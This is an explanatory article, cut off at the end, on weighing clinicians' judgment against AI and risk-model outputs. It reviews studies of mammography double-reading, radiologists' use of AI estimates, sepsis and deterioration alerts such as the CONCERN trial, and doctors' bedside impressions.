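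The figures don't show that, because they leave out what happened to the women whom the panels dismissed. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose risk it puts at 3% or more, whether a radiologist or the AI flagged her. The radiologists flag many women with a risk just above 3%, while the AI flags 86 women with a risk of 22% and 1,800 with a risk close to zero. This panel would treat both kinds of flag alike and still produce results much like those in the table. But if the 1,800 dismissed women had a 3% risk, about 54 of them would have had cancer, and the table would look the same.

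Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they write that panels may have recalled fewer of the cases the AI flagged because the signs were "less obvious for a radiologist", rather than because they mistrusted the AI. They plan to count the interval cancers among the women who were not recalled once enough time has passed.

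The London study followed the flagged women whom human readers ruled out at arbitration. Arbitration ruled out a larger share of flagged women when the AI was one of the initial readers, and this was as true of women later found to have cancer as of healthy women. The human readers were therefore stricter with the AI's cases but no better at telling which women had cancer. Distrust could explain this, since 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, but the AI may also have flagged faint signs that people find hard to see.

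Panels also clear some women who have cancer when no AI is involved. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that women flagged by one of two human readers but then cleared by a panel were more likely to have cancer later than women both readers had cleared.

### Hiding where the opinion came from

Hiding the source of a flag is one way to tell whether a radiologist dismisses it out of distrust or because the signs are faint. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, did this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A radiologist or an AI marked suspicious areas, then a second reader, always a radiologist, saw the marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomized who read first and whether the second reader was told if the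 marks came from a person or an AI.

When AI and human first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision by the second reader were about twice as high if the first opinion came from the AI. Telling second readers the source of the first opinion raised the share of cases in which they corrected a mistake, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Many of its false alarms were on harmless calcium deposits, and second readers rejected 63% of the false alarms on large deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first opinion was correct, but not for how obvious any mistake was. The second readers also knew how accurate the AI was supposed to be, so some extra suspicion was reasonable.

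They also rejected 13 correct flags, all from the AI. They knew the source in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so knowing that a flag came from an AI was probably not the main reason for rejecting it. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which suggests that faint signs played a part.

Greater suspicion did not offset the AI's extra false alarms. The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and for 85.0% when a radiologist read first.

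Second readers were much better at removing flags than at adding them, no matter who read first. They were right 193 of the 206 times they removed a flag, but only 20 of the 75 times they flagged a breast that the first reader had passed. These rates would differ in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer and readers usually have earlier images.

### When the AI finds nothing

A radiologist can also see a possible cancer in a mammogram that the AI judged normal. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two people and an AI read mammograms from 15,356 women in Germany. Together they found 115 cancers. Ten of these were cancers that only the AI flagged, but it missed 13 that a person had flagged. Adding the AI also increased the number of cases sent to the panel from 1,403 to 2,264.

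Radiologists and the AI tended to miss different cancers. Nine of the ten that only the AI flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a relatively low-risk type. Of the 13 that the AI missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

Radiologists can't safely turn such patterns into a rule about when to trust an AI. In the German study, the AI flagged 36 of the 39 smallest invasive tumours, while the average human reader flagged 28. But according to Sossavi and colleagues' summary, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, by van Winkel and colleagues (2025), found that AI tended to overlook very small tumours without calcium deposits.

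Radiologists who see the AI's output while they read may also miss cancers they would have found alone. In Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 experiment with 27 readers, wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI misled even very experienced radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues that used a real AI. Ten readers assessed 60 cases without the AI, then again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes.

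For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eyes settled on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so inattention may not fully explain the drop. Some readers may have seen the cancer and decided it couldn't be serious because the AI had not marked it.

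False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. This may be because the AI showed a score with each mark, and low scores reassured the readers. For example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall one healthy woman when they had no AI, but only two did after seeing three AI marks with scores of 10% to 35%. Both rounds used difficult cases, so neither figure would apply to ordinary screening.

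The first readers in London and Aberdeen gave their opinions without seeing the AI's, so its silence could not have influenced them.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

Radiologists who see an AI's estimate also have to judge how much it adds to what they have already seen. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested this with 227 radiologists. They estimated the chance that patients had various chest problems. They always had the X-ray, and sometimes also an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both.

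The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Very confident estimates improved their accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, made the radiologists more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with a version of Bayes' rule:

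log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. The likelihood ratio must also allow for overlap between the AI's reading and the radiologist's, as it did with the mottled skin the nurse noticed. It should therefore compare patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist.

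Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a high estimate from the AI. Among all patients, such an estimate is six times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. Among patients whose X-rays look like this one, it is only 1.5 times as common, because both readings rely on the same shadow. The correct probability is 27%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap gets 60%. If he also gives the AI only half its proper weight (b = 0.5), he gets 38%.

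So the two mistakes can partly cancel out. But if the AI's estimate had contained entirely new information, 60% would have been correct and his 38% much too low.

Both mistakes together best explained the radiologists' estimates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone would still leave a radiologist better off with the AI's estimate than without it. Ignoring the overlap, however, can make the estimate harmful. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people again gave an AI's estimates too little weight, although the AI was often more accurate than they were.

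Agarwal and colleagues defined the correct answer as the average opinion of five chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the clinical history. That is a weakness, since radiologists who had also seen the history may have agreed with the specialists more often partly because they had the same information. The AI dates from 2019, and radiologists who gave too little weight to a better one would lose more accuracy.

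Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or an AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

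### Fractures, lung nodules and blood clots

In some other kinds of imaging, radiologists have usually been right when they disagreed with an AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with a brittle-bone disease. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the majority was right in 76 of them. A single radiologist who disagreed with the AI would probably have been right less often than the majority was.

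*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one difference in 546. A specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two scans. But the specialist was also a radiologist and could have shared the original radiologists' blind spots.

The largest record from routine practice concerns blood clots in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans from one US hospital system, which introduced an AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

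The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The rejection rates alone aren't enough to tell which. If 20% of the AI's positive findings were false, for example, radiologists rejected too many in the first year and too few in the second. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

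Some patients had another scan within 30 days, which gives a hint about who was right. The published percentages imply that this group included 26 patients in whom a radiologist had rejected the AI's finding of a clot. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of them had no clot and eight had one. The radiologist might have been wrong about those eight on the first scan, but a clot can also form between scans, and doctors are more likely to rescan patients who are still unwell.

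The opposite disagreement, in which only the radiologist had found a clot, occurred in 48 of the rescanned patients. In 26 of them, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. That doesn't show the radiologist was wrong, because treatment may have cleared the clot. Even among rescanned patients in whom both had found a clot the first time, both found one again in only 36%.

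## Does a clinician's impression at the bedside add to a risk score?

Radiologists and AI mostly work from the same image, but a doctor or nurse at the bedside can notice things that aren't in the patient's record. *Clinical gestalt* is a clinician's overall impression of a patient, formed without a scoring rule. Doctors' impressions have often been more accurate than simple scores at recognizing an infection or a blood clot. They have been less accurate at predicting death, and few studies have checked whether they improve on a good model's estimate.

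### What a record leaves out

Hospital models work mainly from electronic records. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer points out that these records leave out how patients walk and how they answer questions. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, gives an example in the same article. Her unit tried a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and nurses heard that it could help detect bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking are earlier signs, and the sensor measured none of them. The hospital decided against the sensor because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

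Records can also fail to show a change in a patient. Her slow, vague answers may mean little to someone meeting her for the first time, but they will alarm a nurse who talked with her yesterday.

*Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) tested simple bedside signs in 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital for whom nurses had called an emergency team. Of these patients, 224 died within 24 hours. A model using eight signs predicted the deaths with an area under the curve of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for NEWS. Four of the signs were cold skin, laboured breathing, an altered mental state and slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip. Two of the 520 patients with none of these four signs died, compared with 116 of the 857 with two or more.

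This comparison gives the bedside signs an advantage. Sebat and colleagues fitted their model to the same patients they tested it on, while NEWS has fixed weights. Two of the eight signs, altered mental state and extra oxygen, are also part of NEWS. And 93% of the patients had a high NEWS, of 5 or more, which made it harder to tell them apart by score.

The signs also overlap. Ashen, blue or mottled skin multiplied the odds of death by 3.2 on its own, but by only 1.6 after adjusting for the other seven signs.

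### First impressions of infection

Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, studied 444 adults who came to a hospital in Basel, Switzerland, with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. After a short first assessment, a senior emergency doctor rated the probability of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10 and said whether the patient had a more than 50% chance of dying within 30 days. The doctors did not yet have blood results or scans, but they knew the vital signs and the triage nurse's notes, so their judgments and the risk scores used some of the same evidence.

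The median rating was 8.2 for patients who turned out to have a bacterial infection and 2.3 for those with a viral one. The ratings had an area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker doctors often use to look for infection, and 0.65 for NEWS.

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) describes a larger test at one urban teaching hospital. Across 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients, 59 senior doctors rated the chance of sepsis 15 minutes after the patient arrived. Their ratings had an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores and 0.84 for a machine-learning model using the data available at that point.

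### How a suspicion can become a diagnosis

The sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital gave them that diagnosis at discharge. This may make the doctors' judgment look more accurate than it was. An emergency doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, starts antibiotics and writes the suspicion in the notes, and colleagues who read those notes may be more likely to diagnose sepsis later.

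Suppose 40 of 100 patients have sepsis, and a doctor is only guessing which ones. He suspects it in 50 patients, and 20 of them have it, as do 20 of the other 50. If his colleagues diagnose sepsis in 30 of the patients he suspected and 10 of the others, he will seem to have real insight.

Espejo and colleagues guarded against this better. Laboratory tests that matched the clinical diagnosis settled 201 cases, and experts who did not know the doctors' ratings decided the rest. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases with the most certain diagnoses. The doctors' impressions may still have influenced the final diagnoses, because doctors who suspect a bacterial infection may order more tests for one.

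Predicting death avoids most of this problem, since a doctor's opinion can affect a patient's treatment but not how a death is classified. The Basel doctors had no clear advantage in predicting death, with an area under the curve of 0.84 against 0.83 for NEWS. Both figures take account of age and sex, which help to predict death on their own. Only 29 patients died, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

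The doctors also greatly overestimated the danger. They gave 82 patients a more than 50% chance of dying within 30 days, but only 16 (about 20%) died. Still, the odds of death were 6.7 times as high when the doctor answered "yes", or 3.4 times as high after adjusting for age and sex. The doctors' impressions therefore added information beyond age and sex, but Espejo and colleagues do not report whether they added any to NEWS.

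### Weak scores and strong models

Beating a standard warning score is a modest achievement. Arvelo and colleagues note that common scores often detect fewer than 25% of deteriorations. The best machine-learning score in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* ranked patients clearly better than NEWS did.

A randomized trial in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, compared doctors' impressions with a stronger risk score than those in the earlier studies. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score, RISKINDEX, used machine learning on routine blood tests, age and sex to predict which of 1,303 emergency patients would die within 31 days. The doctors answered questions about how concerned they were, how severe the illness was and whether a death would surprise them. The table compares areas under the curve from this trial and the two earlier studies.

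| Study | Outcome | Doctors | Simple scores | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espejo and colleagues | Bacterial infection | 0.87 | 0.63–0.65 | Not tested |
| *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* | Sepsis | 0.90 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.84 |
| Espejo and colleagues | Death within 30 days | 0.84 | 0.82–0.83 | Not tested |
| ReachMD | Death within 31 days | 0.73–0.76 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.84 |

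The doctors' biggest advantage was in recognizing infection, which NEWS was not designed to do. In Maastricht, doctors predicted death slightly better than most simple scores but less well than RISKINDEX. RISKINDEX used nothing visible at the bedside, not even vital signs, so combining it with the doctors' impressions might have worked better than either alone, but ReachMD does not report a test of this.

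Timing may explain part of the difference between the two machine-learning models. The sepsis model used the record 15 minutes after a patient arrived, when it contains little, whereas RISKINDEX had blood results. But the doctors in the sepsis study still did better than the model when the researchers gave it data from the first hour.

Researchers who develop a decision aid rarely check whether it outperforms doctors' judgment. Schriger and colleagues reviewed 171 studies of such aids in one emergency medicine journal. According to JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment*, 131 of the studies were prospective, and only 15 of those compared the aid with doctors' judgment. Schriger and colleagues found six more comparisons published elsewhere. The aid did better than doctors in two of the 21 comparisons. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*,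 reports that doctors did better in 29% and that most of the rest were ties or had mixed results.

This looks very different from the review by Grove and colleagues, in which people seldom beat a mechanical rule. One likely reason is that emergency doctors examine their patients, whereas many of the older studies gave the clinician and the formula the same data. Many emergency aids are also very simple, and some are a single test. The results therefore support trusting a doctor over a short checklist more than over a model that uses the whole record.

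### Blood clots and experience

Doctors who suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can judge its probability themselves or use a score such as Wells or Geneva. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* (Thomas, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of 1,038 patients in which doctors' judgment had an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. The Wells score includes the doctor's judgment of whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. The revised Geneva score has no such item, which may be one reason it did worse.

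A much larger analysis, of 52 studies with 55,268 patients, found little difference between doctors' judgment and the Wells score. Judgment had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 51%, compared with 84% and 58% for the score with a cutoff of 2. Most of the studies did not test every method, so differences between their patients may have hidden an advantage of one over the other.

Thomas and colleagues report that doctors' impressions tend to be more accurate with experience, and that it is unclear how far to trust those of inexperienced doctors. Less experienced doctors in Maastricht were also worse at predicting death. A score's results vary less with who fills it in.

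The two infection studies each took place at one hospital and used senior doctors' impressions, so neither shows how well a junior doctor would judge patients at night. The Basel team recruited patients only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and could not record how experienced each doctor was.

### Gut feelings about sick children

Family doctors see many feverish children, very few of whom have a serious infection. Van den Bruel and colleagues studied what happens when a doctor finds nothing alarming but still feels that something is wrong. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* describes their study, in which 121 doctors assessed nearly 4,000 children in Belgium. Only 21 of the children had a serious infection.

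The doctors' ordinary assessments would have missed six serious cases. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six, but with 44 false alarms, according to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* that affect when seriously ill children reach hospital.

The feeling was present in 33% of the missed cases and at least 1.1% of the children without a serious infection, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 30. With only six missed cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 70.

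Serious infections were so rare in these children that only two of the 46 who prompted a gut feeling had one, or about 4%. Sending all 46 to hospital would be worthwhile only if missing a serious infection were more than 22 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Examining the children again the next morning is much less of a burden, so it could be worthwhile at a lower risk.

Parents' concern was the strongest trigger for doctors' gut feelings. Parents know how their child usually behaves when ill, so these feelings may partly reflect evidence that only the parents have.

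Later studies found less value in gut feeling. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and similar infections at 244 English practices. Doctors' and nurses' gut feelings were more common in children with signs such as fast breathing, wheezing and pallor. After adjustment for such factors, a gut feeling did not predict whether the child would come back sicker. So gut feeling may have added little to signs the clinician could have written down. But children who prompted a gut feeling were more likely to get antibiotics or a referral, which may have stopped some from getting worse.

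*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a hospital study of feverish children, also found that clinicians' gut feeling was of limited use, particularly when it came from trainees. A sense of reassurance was more useful and predicted that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

### Alerts that pick up clinicians' suspicions

A clinician's impression that adds little to a risk score on average could still be important when it conflicts with the data. *From Sentiment to Signal* argues that the tone of clinical notes adds almost nothing to severity scores, but that the team's assessment is informative when it differs from the patient's measurements. The paper proposes measuring that difference, but this idea still needs a prospective test.

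Sepsis models make such disagreements harder to interpret because their estimates can reflect what staff already suspect. Suppose the nurse is worried by the woman's mottled knees and takes her blood pressure twice in an hour. A model may raise its estimate because of the extra measurements, even if both readings are normal. If he then treats the higher estimate as independent support for his worry, he counts the mottling twice.

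Some sepsis models could rely heavily on how long patients have been in hospital and how often staff take measurements. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), a model given only this information had an area under the curve of 0.761. Adding the results of the measurements raised it only to 0.779.

According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, had an area under the curve of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

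The second version of the sepsis model is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the sepsis cases it caught, the model typically flagged the patient between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. But a nurse may have been worried before the order, so the model's real lead over clinicians could be shorter.

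### Who turns out right?

Most warnings from the second Epic model are false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about 74% to 87% of these patients without examining anyone. Radiologists who rejected an AI's flags were also likely to be right because most of those flags were false.

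The chance that a particular alert is right can be lower still, because the model keeps updating its score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a positive predictive value of 14.5% when they counted patients and 4% when they counted individual predictions.

The definition of sepsis also makes it hard to check dismissed alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient had signs of organ failure. If a nurse and doctor dismiss an alert and nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, the patient cannot count as a missed case. If they act on a false alarm and order both, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may count as a correct prediction.

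Some evidence suggests that responding to alerts helps. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reviews a study of another sepsis model, TREWS, in 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and may have been slower when cases were unusual or hard to treat. The study also leaves out false alarms, which clinicians were right to reject.

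In Maastricht, doctors saw the RISKINDEX score for 644 patients. The risk it gave was higher or lower than the doctor expected for about half of them, but doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644. They may have given the score too little weight. But a higher risk of death does not by itself call for a different treatment, so many of these disagreements about risk probably gave doctors no reason to change the plan.

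In *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025) compared a machine-learning model with doctors' decisions about when patients could leave intensive care at the Cleveland Clinic. The two disagreed on 307 of 1,986 patient-days, and the researchers went back to the charts to see why.

| What the charts showed | Patient-days |
|---|---|
| The patient was medically ready to leave | 193 |
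| The patient had a medical reason to stay, such as a procedure or new confusion | 61 |
| The doctors wanted to watch the patient for longer | 28 |
| The model had wrong or outdated data | 25 |

Most of the patients who were ready left later the same day, so many disagreements were only about a few hours. The doctors had a good reason to keep the patient on 86 patient-days (28%). On 25 of these, a doctor or nurse could see at a glance that the patient still needed treatment such as dialysis, high levels of oxygen or drugs to maintain blood pressure, but the model's data did not show it.

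The model's predictions that a patient was not ready for discharge were also informative. Patients whom doctors discharged despite such a prediction were about twice as likely to die or return to intensive care within 72 hours as patients the model predicted were ready. Overall, about 6.5% of discharged patients had one of these outcomes, so the rates were probably about 8% and 4%. Most discharges against the model's prediction went well, but the prediction was a good reason to examine the patient again.

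### A sepsis alert and a dialysis patient

A nurse can accept that a patient may have sepsis and still have good reason to reject the treatment an alert triggers. Scientific American describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

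Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove extra fluid normally, and he warned that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The catheter was no reason to think that the woman didn't have sepsis. It mattered because it made the treatment more dangerous, which raises the threshold for giving it. Suppose fluids do nine times as much good for a patient with sepsis as they do harm to one without it. Giving them is then worthwhile when the risk of sepsis is above 10%. If kidney failure makes the harm nine times as great, the threshold rises to 50%. A 20% risk would justify fluids for most patients but not for her. (Her own risk was probably higher than that, given her blood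 pressure.)

Like Meehl's broken leg, the catheter is hard to mistake for anything else. But kidney failure is common in hospitals, so the protocol could have included an exception for it.

The story doesn't prove that Hart was right. It is his account, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared, and fluids might have done her no harm. The doctor's decision gives Hart some support, but the doctor made it after hearing his argument. Still, Hart had a specific reason to object, and the charge nurse could have checked it by looking at the patient.

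## Can the observation be given to the model instead?

Adam Hart's argument about the dialysis catheter might never have started if the sepsis protocol had included a question about kidney failure. Other conflicts could also be resolved by giving the model the missing observation. A nurse who sees mottled knees can weigh them against the model's 2% estimate himself, or enter them as data and let the model compute a new estimate. Entering them makes sense if people are better at noticing something than at judging how much it matters.

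### Noticing and weighing

In a 1966 review of comparisons between clinicians and formulas, the psychologist Jack Sawyer separated gathering data from combining them. A person or an instrument can gather the data, and a person or a formula can combine them. So a nurse who records the state of a patient's skin still contributes his judgment, even if a formula calculates the risk.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argues that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. He gives the example of chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which moves to look at.

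He also describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom died. Pathologists rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. But a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival, so the pathologists had recorded useful information that they didn't use in their overall ratings.

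The comparison is slightly biased toward the formula. The pathologists rated severity, which is not quite the same as predicting survival, while the formula's weights were based on how long patients had lived. Pathologists may seldom learn how long their patients live. Hospital staff often lack such feedback too, which is a reason to let a formula weigh their observations.

Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, similarly found that people's overall predictions were less accurate than those of a rule that combined their smaller judgments without letting them change the result.

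Consistency explains part of the advantage. Researchers have fitted formulas to experts' judgments, without using outcomes, and found that such a formula often predicts better than the expert it imitates. Dawes reports that this happened for 26 of 29 judges diagnosing psychosis or neurosis from a questionnaire. The formula applies the expert's usual policy to every case, whereas the expert's judgment varies with mood and context.

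### Three ways to enter an observation

The most direct way to give the model the observation is to add a coded field, such as a box for mottled skin. With enough past cases, the model can learn how much mottling should change an estimate based on the rest of the record, which the nurse could only guess. If mottling has a likelihood ratio of 2 among patients with this woman's record, as in the earlier example, entering it raises her estimated risk from 2% to about 4%, and entering clear skin for a similar patient lowers the estimate to about 1%. But if nurses fill in the box only when they see mottling, the model can't distinguish clear skin from skin that nobody checked.

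Another way is to use a person's judgment as a predictor. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reports that early warning tools often include nurses' worry as a reason to call for help, although what nurses mean by worry is not always clear. A model can still use their worry if nurses are reasonably consistent, because past cases show how often patients who worried a nurse later deteriorated.

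A large Danish trial let nurses choose how much weight to give their own observations. In *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022) randomized eight hospitals to start with either the ordinary NEWS or a version that nurses could adjust after assessing the patient, then had the hospitals switch. Among 90,964 patients, 4.6% died within 30 days under the adjustable score and 4.3% under the ordinary one. The difference could be due to chance, and the adjustable score met the criterion the researchers had set in advance for being no worse, which allowed mortality to be up to half a percentage point higher. However, more surgical patients died under the adjustable score, and the researchers advise caution in using it for them.

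The trial tested whether nurses' judgment could safely reduce the number of routine measurements. It barely reduced them, with nurses scoring each patient 3.10 times a day instead of 3.14. The trial didn't test a formula in which the weight given to nurses' assessments was estimated from past outcomes.

That weight might have been difficult to learn. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, observed 32 nurses on 15 Danish wards. Nurses could subtract up to four points from the score or add up to six, but each ward's management set its own rules, so two extra points could mean different things on different wards. Busy nurses also sometimes left the scoring to students or healthcare assistants.

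The third way is to correct a wrong input. At the Cleveland Clinic, wrong or outdated data accounted for 25 of the 307 disagreements about discharge from intensive care. A correction doesn't require a new field or weight, but it can introduce bias if nurses recheck only the readings they disagree with. Blood pressure varies from minute to minute, so if a nurse retakes only the alarming readings and keeps the second result, patients will look healthier than they are.

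### The CONCERN trial

The CONCERN early warning system infers nurses' worry from their charting, so nurses don't have to enter it. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, explain that nurses who notice a subtle change tend to check the patient more often and write more in the record. The system uses how often staff recorded vital signs, commented on them and wrote notes in the previous 12 hours; what the notes contained; whether staff gave as-needed drugs or withheld other drugs; and when they did these things.

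A formula combines these signals into a green, yellow or red score beside the patient's name. The designers set it to mark 2% to 3% of patients red and 20% to 25% yellow. Taking a patient's blood pressure in the middle of the night can raise the score even if the reading is normal.

Like some sepsis models, CONCERN therefore can't give a nurse an independent check on his own worry. But its dependence on staff behaviour is deliberate, because doctors often have no time to read nurses' notes and may not know that a nurse is worried, which they can learn from the score.

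Rossetti and colleagues randomized whole hospital units, because staff who move between patients could otherwise have carried information from one group to the other. Staff saw the scores on some units but not on the others. CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* reports that the trial included 74 units in two US health systems.

In April 2025, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported the results of the year-long trial, which included more than 60,000 patients. Patients on units using CONCERN had a risk of death more than 35% lower than patients receiving usual care. If 2% of patients would otherwise have died, that would mean about seven fewer deaths per 1,000. Their risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, and they were about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care, which is consistent with doctors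 acting sooner.

The size of the effect calls for caution. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomized trials of systems for spotting deterioration and found that no type of system clearly reduced deaths. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death could plausibly have been from 39% lower to more than twice as high. The review left the CONCERN trial out of that calculation because the trial included intensive care units.

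The CONCERN researchers also published a correction in 2026. Reports of the original results said hospital stays were about 11% shorter, but Yin and colleagues give a corrected figure of 4%. They still describe the risk of death as lower.

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it can't show how much of any benefit came from the charting data. Staff also received training and a new display. Displaying an ordinary risk score and providing the same training might have had some of the same effect.

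The claim that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods needs similar care. A system can detect deterioration earlier just by flagging more patients, and CONCERN gives about a quarter of patients a yellow or red score.

### Adding concern to vital signs

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested whether adding charting patterns to vital signs improves predictions of death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. They used records of 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 US hospitals.

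| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs only | 24% | 12% |
| How often staff recorded observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The combined model found more of the patients who deteriorated and raised fewer false alarms for each one it found. But the vital-signs model was a standard score with fixed points, while Wan and colleagues fitted the combined and charting-only models to patient data, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison with the charting-only model is fairer, and the combined model's gain over it suggests that vital signs and charting data overlap only partly.

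Charting records a nurse's concern imperfectly. The nurse researcher Kelly Gleason, interviewed by CODEX Learning Hub, points out that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, a nurse may take vital signs on time but enter them much later. The system could then miss the nurse's concern just when a patient is getting worse.

A CONCERN score also doesn't show the doctor what the nurse saw. Gleason notes that the extra checks may start with a worried relative or a care assistant. A yellow score could reflect mottled knees, new confusion or a daughter's remark that her mother isn't herself, so the doctor still has to ask the nurse.

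### When a form doesn't work

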